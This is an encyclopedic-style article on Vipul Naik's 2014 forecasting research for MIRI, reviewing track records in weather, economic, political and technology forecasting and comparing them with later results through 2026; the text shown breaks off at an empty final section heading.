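# Vipul Naik's 2014 survey of forecasting track records for MIRI

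## Why MIRI commissioned the survey, 2013 to 2014

Between April and July 2014, Vipul Naik, a mathematician by training, published a series of posts on how well people have forecast the weather, the economy, political events and new technology. The posts appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). Naik wrote them as a contractor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit that works on the risks of machines more intelligent than people. MIRI cared most about forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do about the full range of human intellectual work, would arrive. Nobody had a track record on that question, so Naik looked at fields where forecasters do have one.

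Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, its director when Naik worked there, had earlier described it in a Reddit Q&A as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". Its researchers wanted to work out mathematically, in advance, how to make a very capable AI "friendly", meaning safe and beneficial for people. That plan only makes sense if someone can know enough about AI decades ahead to do something useful about it now. Muehlhauser was not sure anyone could, and spent part of 2013 trying to find out.

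### Muehlhauser's two limits

Muehlhauser set out his own view of AI timelines in *When Will AI Be Created?*, which MIRI published on 15 May 2013. He began with a 2009 video conversation between Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that within one to ten decades people would build an AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed them. Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allow this, but "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to him. Muehlhauser remarked that the two estimates have wildly different consequences for policy.

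Muehlhauser's own answer in 2013 was that nobody should be 70% confident that human-level AI is less than 30 years away (before 2043), or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away (after 2113). Anyone who accepts both limits must give more than a 30% chance to AI taking longer than 30 years, and more than a 30% chance to it arriving within 100 years. Naik (2014) quoted this answer at length in *Claim* a year later.

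Muehlhauser thought that this constrained his beliefs "quite a lot", though he conceded that he had not explained his reasoning in great detail. It does rule out Aaronson's few thousand years, if Aaronson held that view with any confidence. But a person could give 60% to AGI before 2043 or 60% to AGI after 2113 and still pass the test, and those two forecasts would justify spending a research budget in quite different ways.

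Other people gave more specific estimates in the same year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, includes two of them in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. The journalist Kevin Drum extrapolated from computer hardware and got a date around 2040. Fallenstein and Mennen started from the age of the field, which was about 60 years. Using a statistical distribution that suits waits of unknown length, they got a median of about 60 more years before a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. Each estimate depends on the method chosen, and nobody can check the methods against the actual arrival of AGI until it happens.

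### The thread with Jonah Sinick

Aaronson had also asked how people should act on the conclusion that AI might be dangerous, given how little anyone knows about it. His question started a long email exchange between Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick, a researcher whom MIRI had asked to look for evidence in history. The emails ran from 15 June to 14 August 2013, and *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) reproduces them nearly as written.

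The two men had already talked to Aaronson and found that his objection rested mostly on when he expected AI to arrive. (In the emails, Muehlhauser gave Aaronson's estimate as "several centuries", not a few thousand years.) Aaronson told them that his views on the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he thought there was any significant chance of AI within a few decades. Muehlhauser therefore gave Sinick a harder objection to develop, one that does not depend on AI being remote. If AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century, how could anyone know what to do about it so far in advance?

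Muehlhauser suspected that it might be "very hard to nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" with targeted action, which might have no lasting effect, miss its target, or backfire. If so, Yudkowsky's mathematics of friendly AI was a poor bet, and people who worried about AGI would do better to improve institutions and spread good reasoning, which help in any crisis. MIRI was paying Sinick to develop this argument, which counted against MIRI's own main activity.

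One of the first cases was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book for the Club of Rome, a think tank, about what happens when population and resource use keep growing. Many people remembered it as a failed prophecy of doom. Sinick began with material about the book, and by 22 June he had concluded that the project was "a priori doomed to failure", because the oldest of the four authors was about 31, two had not finished their doctorates, and they appeared to have missed the obvious point that people substitute other resources for scarce ones. He drew a lesson for MIRI, whose staff were also young and inexperienced, and was ready to stop investigating the book.

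Muehlhauser replied by asking whether the book's analysis had missed the mark, since without knowing that they could only guess whether age and prestige predict accuracy. Sinick then read most of the book and reported on 7 July that it made very few strong claims. Its central claim was that if resource use keeps growing exponentially, society will probably collapse by 2100. The fourth chapter discussed substitution at length. In June the book had counted as evidence against long-range forecasting, but now it was hardly evidence either way, because there was very little in a conditional claim about 2100 that could be scored in 2013.

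Naik was not yet working for MIRI, but he had discussed the book with Sinick, who passed on two of his remarks on 17 June. The first concerned a 2008 paper in which Graham Turner argued that the book's projections had held up so far, implying that readers should also trust the later ones. Naik pointed out that a model may make unremarkable claims about the next few decades and bold claims about the decades after that. If a model projects 40 years of growth and then a collapse, its record for those 40 years will look just like that of a model that projects growth for ever, so its early success is little evidence for the collapse.

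Naik also remarked that modellers design their models to do well in the near term, so good early predictions are only weak evidence for a model. Predictions that improve over time are stronger evidence.

Svante Arrhenius's case looked more encouraging at first. In 1896 the Swedish chemist calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air increased. Muehlhauser and a co-author had drafted a paragraph that credited him with estimating the effect of a doubling to within 2°C, but cut it because they had no time to check it. Sinick found that the chemistry was sound and that scientists still use the same equation for how temperature depends on carbon dioxide. But Arrhenius badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to benefit humanity.

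His contemporaries mostly ignored him. Sinick concluded that if they had believed him and burned more coal to improve the climate, they would have done more harm than good. Whether this counts as a success or a failure for long-range forecasting depends on whether one scores the physics or the advice, and the advice mattered at least as much for MIRI's purposes.

Even a long list of such stories would have been a biased sample. When Sinick posted the planned cases in his 2013 introduction to the project on LessWrong, the researcher Carl Shulman commented that many were famous because somebody turned out to be right or had a large impact. Shulman concluded that the ratio of successes to failures in the list was "almost meaningless", though he thought systematic differences between them could still be interesting. Sinick found the criticism too strong and replied that he and Muehlhauser were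 not simply counting hits. But finding systematic differences takes a fair number of well-understood cases, and Sinick had few. He could not link Cold War education programmes to how the Cold War ended, and he found nobody who could confirm that a think tank set up with Ford Foundation money had helped India through its 1991 financial crisis.

MIRI published its summary, *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), on 4 September. MIRI said it had studied too few cases to draw any confident conclusions about its core questions.

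### The 2014 contract

Sinick recommended Naik to MIRI. Naik writes in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, a page on his personal website, that Muehlhauser interviewed him over Skype in November 2013 and that the work began on 15 January 2014. He first prepared a quick overview of how the world's computing power is distributed, which Muehlhauser wrote up in February, and then moved on to forecasting. Naik stopped working for MIRI in August 2014, before starting a full-time job elsewhere.

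The new project drew on a different kind of evidence. Sinick had taken up famous individuals and books one at a time, whereas Naik looked for studies in which somebody had collected a large number of forecasts and checked them all. That goes a long way towards meeting Shulman's objection, because the forgotten failures stay in the count. The main posts of 2014 were these:

- **April to July:** reviews of earlier studies of forecasting accuracy, including contests between statistical methods and surveys of economists. Other posts dealt with weather and climate, rare events, general-purpose forecasting, scenario analysis and the field of futures studies. *Domains of forecasting* is an index of the fields that Naik had looked into "at least somewhat", and *Communicating forecast uncertainty* deals with how forecasters tell the public what they do not know.
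- **25 July:** *Claim*, in which Naik argued that describing several possible futures is a better way to think about AI than putting numbers on dates.
- **30 July:** a closing post with twelve pieces of advice for anyone who makes forecasts, half of them with a comment on how the advice bears on forecasting AI progress.

Naik wrote in July that he wanted to see which approaches to thinking about AI progress looked more promising and which less. He was not trying to predict AI.

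Naik was also open about how limited his research was. Posts carried a note that they arose from his work for MIRI but that MIRI had not formally vetted them. In the closing post he called the research behind his posts on particular fields "rather superficial" and asked readers to treat them only as starting points. He recommended two standard works, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, a long study of how well political experts predict events, and J. Scott Armstrong's handbook *Principles of Forecasting*, but admitted that he had read neither and knew them only through summaries and shorter pieces by Tetlock and Armstrong. (Sinick had not read Tetlock's book either, although Muehlhauser had urged him to in June 2013.) Readers who want to judge how reliable one of Naik's findings is therefore need to check the study he took it from.

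### How to score a forecast

Those studies share a few terms. The *forecasting horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A *baseline* is a simple rule that a forecasting method must beat to count as skillful. The most common baseline is "no change", the forecast that next year will be like this year.

In this example, with invented figures, inflation is 2% and a forecaster predicts it one year ahead, four years in a row.

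| Year | Actual inflation | "No change" baseline | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Average miss, in points | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The forecaster has shown no skill on this record, because the baseline, which takes no effort to produce, also misses by an average of one percentage point.

The table also shows *bias*, the tendency to err in the same direction. All four forecasts are too high, by one point on average, while the baseline is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Subtracting one point from each forecast reduces the average miss to 0.25, far better than the baseline, so the forecaster evidently knows something about inflation despite the bias.

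*Efficiency* means using all the information available when the forecast was made. By the third year the forecaster had already overestimated twice, and ignored those errors. A forecaster can also be inefficient without being biased, for instance by ignoring oil prices and overestimating as often as underestimating. Naik noted that researchers can rarely prove that a set of forecasts is efficient. They can only test for particular kinds of inefficiency and fail to find them.

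The *calibration* of probability forecasts is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Good calibration is useful, but it doesn't guarantee an informative forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore also use scoring rules. Under the quadratic rule, for example, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones gets a lower penalty than one who always says "30%".

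Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and AGI will arrive only once. Someone who in 2013 gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2043 might wait 30 years for a single result, which cannot show whether 60% was the right number. Any evidence about that person's judgement or method has to come from other questions with shorter horizons. Muehlhauser himself later examined whether anyone can learn much from forecasts made ten or more years ahead, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019).

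## Weather, the economy and politics: the records reviewed in 2014

### Weather

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and their forecasts improved greatly over the twentieth century. Naik (2014), in *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain*, judged that progress against two baselines. *Persistence* is the forecast that tomorrow will be like today, and *climatology* is the forecast that a day will be like the average for that date in recent years. Persistence is sometimes the better of the two for forecasts a day or two ahead, and climatology is better a week or more ahead. Neither helps much with blizzards or hurricanes. Still, until the end of the nineteenth century nobody had a method that consistently beat both.

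Weather forecasters eventually succeeded by simulating the atmosphere. Air obeys known equations of motion and heat, so anyone who knows the current state of the atmosphere can in principle calculate its later state. Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed this method in 1904. Lewis Fry Richardson tried it by hand, took six weeks to compute a six-hour forecast, and got a badly wrong answer. He published the method in 1922 anyway, convinced that it needed only more data and computing power. In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney ran an improved version on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and needed 24 hours to simulate 24 hours of weather.

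Naik was surprised that enough people believed in Richardson's approach to make weather forecasting one of the first uses of computers. Richardson had no successful forecasts to point to, so his confidence rested on the physics. Anyone who judged forecasting methods by track record alone in 1922 would have rejected his, although it later prevailed.

Simulating the weather takes a lot of computing. The computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and time into steps, and smaller boxes and shorter steps generally give better forecasts. Halving the size of the boxes in all three directions produces eight times as many boxes, and halving the time step doubles the number of steps, so the work grows by a factor of 16. (In general, a grid *x* times as fine in all four dimensions needs about *x*⁴ times the computing.) If computing power doubles every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law,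 it grows 16-fold in about eight years, which is enough for a grid twice as fine. Naik added that accuracy does not keep rising with resolution indefinitely.

One reason is chaos, which makes tiny errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is no longer useful. Forecasters therefore run an *ensemble* of simulations from slightly different starting states and turn the results into probabilities. If 35 of 50 equally likely runs produce rain, the chance of rain is 70%. For forecasts a week or more ahead, they also combine different models.

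Human forecasters still improved on computer weather models in 2014. Naik cited figures from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, which said that people made rain forecasts about 25% better and temperature forecasts about 10% better, and that these percentages had held steady for decades while the models improved. Silver attributed this to people's ability to see patterns and notice when a simulated storm is growing implausibly.

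Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) found a similar advantage in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. Over two decades, forecasters at the American centre improved on two US models by 20–40% when predicting heavy rain a day ahead. But they did not beat the best statistically corrected ensemble forecasts, so some of the human contribution was evidently already replaceable.

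Naik guessed that machine learning, in which a program learns to predict from past examples with little built-in theory, would be most useful for replacing this human adjustment and less useful for the core simulation. He called the guess "uninformed speculation". The result from Novak and colleagues fits his guess about human adjustment, but he was wrong about the core simulation.

In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began daily operation of machine-learning systems that step the weather forward in time in place of the simulation. According to ECMWF (2025), the ensemble version beats the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. It produces forecasts more than ten times as fast and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Its grid spacing is 31 km, against 9 km for the physics-based ensemble, so it made these gains without the finer grids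 whose computing requirements Naik had worked out.

The US weather agency followed in December 2025. NOAA (2025) reports that its main AI model needs 0.3% of the computing its traditional model does, and predicts tropical cyclones' tracks better but their intensity worse. An ensemble of 31 physics-based and 31 AI forecasts beats either group alone on most major measures.

ECMWF's AI ensemble still depends on physics-based modelling. It starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the atmosphere. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, it was also trained on 38 years of reanalysis (past weather reconstructed by combining observations with a physical model) and eight years of estimates from the operational physics-based system. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns from observations alone, though so far it uses only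 some of the available ones.

Physics-based models still sometimes outperform AI models. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reports that two days before New York's biggest snowstorm in a decade, in February 2026, a long-running US model had consistently predicted a major hit, while the AI systems' forecasts were less certain. That is one storm, and many forecasters had hesitated to believe the model because of its past performance. In May, ECMWF (2026) upgraded both its physics-based and AI systems on the same day and reported that the new AI version was better at forecasting waves and snow cover. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) says the centre aims to combine the two approaches, not replace physical modelling.

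Machine learning has not removed the limits that chaos sets on weather forecasts either. ECMWF now runs experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and these match the skill of its physics-based ensemble from the second week on. But Snell (2026) notes in *AIFS-SUBS* that most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks. The remaining skill comes largely from slow, large-scale patterns in the atmosphere, and forecasts for the fourth week shift the odds only slightly from climatology.

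A climate forecast for 2080 depends mainly on estimates of how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how strongly the oceans, ice and clouds will amplify or dampen the warming, and hardly at all on today's weather. An error in either estimate makes the forecast steadily too warm or too cool, and decades pass before anyone can be sure of the error. Climate scientists cannot predict emissions from physics, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes projections for several emissions scenarios.

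### The economy

Economists have no equations as reliable as those of the atmosphere. What they do have is a long record of forecasts, because several organisations regularly ask many forecasters for their predictions and publish the average or median, the *consensus forecast*. Naik (2014), in *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, lists six of these surveys. Researchers have relied mainly on four:

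| Survey | Start | Coverage | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livingston Survey | 1946 | United States | 6 and 12 months, some forecasts for two years |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1968 | United States | 6 quarters, plus a few long-range forecasts |
| Blue Chip Economic Indicators | 1976 | United States | Not given |
| Consensus Forecasts | 1989 | 85 countries | 24 months |

Naik then tabulated twelve papers on how rational such forecasts are. McNees (1978) found bias, but used only three forecasters. Figlewski and Wachtel (1981) concluded from the Livingston Survey that people adjust their inflation expectations to past inflation and do not use all the information available to them. Keane and Runkle (1990) pointed out problems with the methods behind such results. Studies of the larger Blue Chip survey found its consensus forecast unbiased. Swidler and Ketchler (1990) also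 found it efficient, while Batchelor and Dua (1991) found that some of the individual forecasters were biased.

Naik concluded that for well-understood economies such as the United States, the consensus forecast is "not notably biased or inefficient". Ager, Kappler and Osterloh showed in 2009 that it is biased or inefficient for some other countries. The evidence on individual forecasters was less clear, but on the whole it suggested that some of them are biased.

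One theory of why professional forecasters keep making the same error is *rational bias*. Suppose 50 economists all privately expect growth of 2%. If growth is 2%, nobody will remember any one of them for predicting it. An economist who announces 3% will probably be wrong, but will be famous if growth reaches 3%. Laster, Bennett and Geoum developed a theory of this kind in 1999. Ehrbeck and Waldmann had tested a related theory in 1996, in which weaker forecasters imitate the habits of able ones, but found that the biases instead resembled those of forecasters with large errors. Batchelor reported in 2007 that some forecasters were persistently optimistic or pessimistic in ways that existing theories did not predict.

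Naik attributed the consensus's misses mostly to poor data and economic shocks. Readers on LessWrong objected to the explanation about shocks, which one compared to claiming to predict the weather "except for typhoons and floods". Another added that any plan based on the forecasts must allow for their failures being massive. Naik agreed that missing shocks is a flaw, but said that a record spoiled by a few shocks has different implications from one that is wrong "in all sorts of small ways".

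The distinction is fair, but the readers had the stronger argument about planning, because a forecast can pass a test for bias and still fail in the years when people most need it. In a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, An, Jalles and Loungani looked at 153 recessions in 63 countries and found that the consensus forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the year before.

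Long-range forecasts of productivity have a similar weakness. Kishor (2026), in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, examined the ten-year forecasts of US productivity growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. From 1992 to 1998 the forecasters predicted growth of 1.5% a year, but growth over the following decade was 2.1–2.7%. By 2004 they had raised their forecast to 2.5%, just as the internet boom was ending, and growth fell to 1.3%. Kishor concludes that they follow the recent past closely and consistently miss turning points. The two errors have opposite signs, so they largely cancel in an average, and a simple test for bias would hardly detect them.

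The forecasters had an excuse in the 1990s. In February 1997 the official figures showed productivity growth of only 0.7% a year over the previous decade, and statisticians later revised the 1996 figure from 0.8% to 2.7%. A "no change" forecast based on the figures then available would have been less accurate than the economists' forecasts. In February 2023, in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, the forecasters lowered their forecast to 1.3%, and by early 2026 they had raised it to 1.8%. Nobody can check the latest forecast before the mid-2030s, but judging by their record, it reflects recent productivity figures more than what AI will do.

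### Business time series

Many firms forecast sales or prices using only their past values. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues organised competitions to find out which methods do this best. They took real data series, mostly from business and economics, hid the last part of each, and scored the entrants' forecasts against the hidden values. In the third competition, published in 2000, entrants forecast 3,003 series up to six years ahead.

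The organisers reached the same main conclusions in all three rounds before 2014. Complex statistical methods did not necessarily beat simple ones. Averages of several methods generally did better than the individual methods, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. The best method also depended on the forecasting horizon and the measure of accuracy.

Few neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, had entered the competitions. The third attracted only one, and it did poorly. In a separate contest, launched in 2005 with 111 of the same series, the best neural networks matched the best established methods but used much more computing power, and many others did worse than simple rules. Naik thought it "quite possible" that neural networks would win if someone reran the competition a few years later.

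Makridakis and his colleagues reran the competition in 2018 with 100,000 series, and Naik was half right. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an old and simple method that gives recent values more weight. His forecasts were nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three simple methods. But none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat that benchmark.

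In the next round, in 2020, machine learning won outright. Entrants had to forecast sales of individual Walmart products 28 days ahead. The winner averaged several models built from decision trees (not neural networks) and beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%. This was consistent with the advice to average, but the preference for simple methods was wrong where entrants had thousands of related series to learn from. Even so, more than nine in ten teams failed to beat that simple benchmark.

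### Politics

The best-known evidence on political forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts over roughly 20 years. Naik relied on an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner in the online magazine *Cato Unbound*. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predict more of the same.

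Some experts forecast better than others, and Tetlock divided them by how they think. *Hedgehogs* apply one big idea to everything and readily call events certain or impossible. *Foxes* draw on many sources and methods, and doubt themselves more. Hedgehogs did worse than chance, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat the simple rules too, though not by a wide margin.

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers answered questions about world affairs using whatever they could find online. The project pooled their answers and won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2014 Naik considered the project the most reliable source of forecasts on international politics. He took its success to mean that amateurs who can look things up and think like foxes can forecast politics better than political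 scientists.

The tournament is weaker evidence for that than Naik suggests, because it compared ways of gathering and pooling forecasts and did not compare the volunteers with a panel of political scientists. Tetlock's earlier study is more relevant, because his experts did about as well outside their specialities as within them.

Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and the earlier study mostly looked one to five years ahead. Tetlock has written that the experts' accuracy in that study fell towards chance by about the fifth year. MIRI needed to know about forecasts that looked several times as far ahead.

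In 2023 Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or national borders were to change, within 5, 10 or 25 years. The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage at short range. So expert knowledge can still improve forecasts over 25 years. But the researchers had deliberately picked things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the result may not apply to a fast-moving technology.

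### How far to defer to experts

In a post of 14 July 2014, Naik asked what these track records mean for someone deciding whom to believe. He was inclined to start from the majority view of people who know the subject. But he also had a conflicting intuition to listen to people who study forecasting, who may know little about the subject but can point out that its experts often forecast badly. As rules of thumb, he suggested checking the experts' track record where there is one, and trusting them more in fields where they soon learn whether they were right. A commenter added that forecasting is only one kind of expertise, since doctors are notoriously bad at predicting what will happen to their patients but often very good at treating them.

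The two kinds of expert disagreed most sharply about the climate. In 2007 J. Scott Armstrong, the editor of *Principles of Forecasting*, and his colleague Kesten Green audited the IPCC's projections against a list of 140 forecasting principles. They judged 127 of the principles relevant, could rate 89, and concluded that the IPCC had violated 72. They also argued that agreement among experts is not evidence of accuracy, that complex models forecast badly, and that "no change" in global temperature was the better forecast. Armstrong challenged Al Gore to a bet on that forecast, but Gore did not accept.

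In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt (2007) answered that the IPCC's projections had already done better than a forecast of no change. Naik thought this reply careless. In *The insularity critique of climate science* (Naik, 2014), he largely sided with the auditors on procedure, arguing that climate scientists should have followed the forecasting principles or explained why they had not. He also gave reasons for leniency, including that most academic fields ignore one another and that the IPCC offers scenarios more than forecasts. He concluded that climate scientists had probably identified real phenomena, but that readers should be sceptical of "any actual forecasts derived from their work".

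The temperature record since then favours Schmidt. The IPCC's 2007 report projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade for the next two decades, or 0.34°C by 2024. In NASA's record, 2024 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2007, so the IPCC's figure was roughly 0.3°C too low and "no change" was 0.6°C too low. 2024 was exceptionally hot, but the IPCC's projection was also closer for 2021, a relatively cool year. The IPCC's procedure, which Armstrong and Green had audited, broke most of their rules, but its projections were more accurate than theirs.

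Naik had noticed a possible reason in the July post. Armstrong and Green's evidence was about *unaided* expert judgment, which climate scientists arguably do not rely on, since they have physics and computer models.

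## Technology forecasts and the case for scenarios about AI, 2014

People forecasting AI in 2014 had no equations like those that weather and climate scientists rely on. The nearest thing to a track record was how well people had forecast other new technologies. Naik looked at two collections of such forecasts, one in a statistical study for the US Department of Defense and the other in a sceptical book from 1989, and then asked what kind of forecasting made sense for AI.

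### The Tauri Group retrospective

The Defense Department wanted a standard to compare new forecasting methods against, so it had the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, check old technology forecasts. Carie Mullins delivered the main report in August 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team went through 300 documents and found 2,279 forecasts, of which 2,092 were specific enough to assess. Naik cited the 2,092, but the team could verify only 1,055.

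To qualify, a forecast had to specify a technology, an event and a date, which ruled out statements like "robotics will become more important". The team recorded each forecast's method, time horizon and several other attributes, and tested which of them were associated with accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones.

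Six of the eight methods clearly beat random guessing. The other two, qualitative trend analysis and "gaming and scenarios", did only slightly better than guessing, and luck could explain the difference. Naik listed this result in his review of the report but did not mention it in July, when he recommended scenarios for AI.

The 2012 report built on a smaller study of 310 verified forecasts, which the same group published in a journal the next year. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This may be partly because forecasters choose quantitative methods where they already have a long series of data, and such things may be easier to forecast by any method. MIRI mainly needed to know when AGI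 would arrive, but AGI had no data series of its own in 2014.

The two studies differ on the direction of the timing errors. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters predicted dates that were too early about as often as dates that were too late. In the 2012 report, forecasters were "more likely to overestimate the event date", so technologies more often came sooner than predicted. Neither result covers technologies that have not arrived, because a forecast has a timing error only once the event has happened. A confident prediction of something that still does not exist counts as a failure, but not as a forecast that was too early.

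In his 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser wrote that he did not find the comparison with random guessing convincing in the group's 2013 paper or in a 2018 follow-up. The 2012 report, which he did not name, has the same problem. Tetlock asked, for example, whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, so random guesses would be right a third of the time. A question such as "when will the army use driverless trucks?" has no fixed list of answers, so a guesser's success rate depends on the range of years the guesser picks from.

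Muehlhauser had commissioned the follow-up to learn about forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast succeeded if the event happened at most 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. About 35% succeeded.

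| Method | Verified forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

(The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.) Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, although nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Accuracy did not fall at longer horizons this time, with a success rate of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. But under the 30% rule, a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success, which could hide a real decline.

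The rule can also count inaccurate quantities as successes, because the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1980 report predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but the population passed 6.35 billion within about three years, well inside the six-year margin the rule allows for a 20-year forecast. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. The study's results are consistent with Sinick's reading of *The Limits to Growth* in one respect, since Mullins could verify only three forecasts from the book, two of them successful.

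### *Megamistakes* and the exception for computers

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, was more critical in *Megamistakes* (1989), finding most forecasts of growing markets for new technology "grossly optimistic". He argued that forecasters were too enthusiastic about the technology, assumed prices would keep falling without considering what might stop them, and failed to ask whether anyone wanted the product.

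Even the successful technologies spread slowly. Video recorders and microwave ovens both went on sale soon after the Second World War and took more than twenty years to find a large market. Microwave ovens seemed about to become popular in the late 1960s, when consumer advocates reported that they leaked radiation if dropped from a great height. Press reports omitted the height, and buyers stayed away for a few more years.

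Naik first replied that many of these forecasts were wrong only about timing. Schnaars had counted picture phones and videotex, an early system for reading information on a screen, among the failures, but by 2014 people had video calls and the web. Naik argued that an error of a few decades ruins a company that has invested in the product but matters much less to someone who wants a picture of the distant future. He added that Yudkowsky's basic concerns about AI could likewise be right even if the danger came in 2145 instead of 2045.

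This defense of the forecasts has a serious weakness, because without a deadline, no forecast of a possible technology can be proved wrong. MIRI also could not dismiss a difference of a century, since Aaronson's objection to its work was mostly about timing.

Naik's second, stronger reply concerned computing. Schnaars acknowledged that it was an exception, where even boastful predictions had come true, but gave it little space. Naik thought this exception mattered more than everything else in the book, because a technology that keeps growing exponentially will eventually dominate the others. He suggested that computing was different because it is useful for almost everything, so many companies gained from improving it, and because cheaper computing could spread without consumers noticing or having to change their habits.

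Other studies also found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than those in other fields. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. The panel found fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct. Albright attributed their accuracy to trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found greater accuracy in forecasts about computers and robots, though they could not explain why from their data.

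### The "impending death of Moore's law"

Naik saw a strong possibility that computing forecasts were becoming less accurate and that consumers would start to find new computing products less useful. In July he also wrote of the "impending death of Moore's law", the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In an earlier post, *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, he wrote that the law held up well until about 2005. He quoted an article that described the 28-nanometre generation of chips as the last under Moore's law. A reader objected that Intel was already shipping 22-nanometre processors, and Naik, who considered continued progress quite plausible, asked whether the reader would like to bet.

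Moore's law has slowed since then but has not ended. Nvidia's largest graphics processor had 7.1 billion transistors in 2013, and its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion, about 47 times as many, which is a doubling roughly every 2.3 years. Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, however, and the doubling time for each piece is nearly three years. The warning about 28 nanometres was about cost and was closer to correct, because transistors kept shrinking but stopped getting much cheaper.

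Naik was right to distrust a naive extrapolation of Moore's law, but using it to predict the growth of AI computing would have given far too low a figure. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years multiplies it by 32 in ten years. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and even fourfold growth comes to a factor of about a million in ten years. Computing grew faster than transistor counts because companies bought far more chips, ran them for longer and had them designed for the arithmetic used in training.

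There is also little sign that computing forecasts have become worse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasts with results on several benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems' abilities. The median forecast was about right for AI research engineering and hard mathematics, and fairly close for operating a computer and fixing software. It was 20 percentage points too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks, partly because some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend. These forecasts covered only a short period, so they are weak evidence about longer horizons, but the one large error was in the opposite direction to the errors in *Megamistakes*.

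Consumers did not hold AI back either. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release in November 2022. Naik better anticipated what those users would want. In *Beware technological wonderland* (2014), he argued that futurists overrate heavyweight technologies such as 3D videoconferencing, and that text would remain central because it is easy to write, store and search. ChatGPT fit that prediction, since it launched with a text-only interface.

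### Why Naik preferred scenarios

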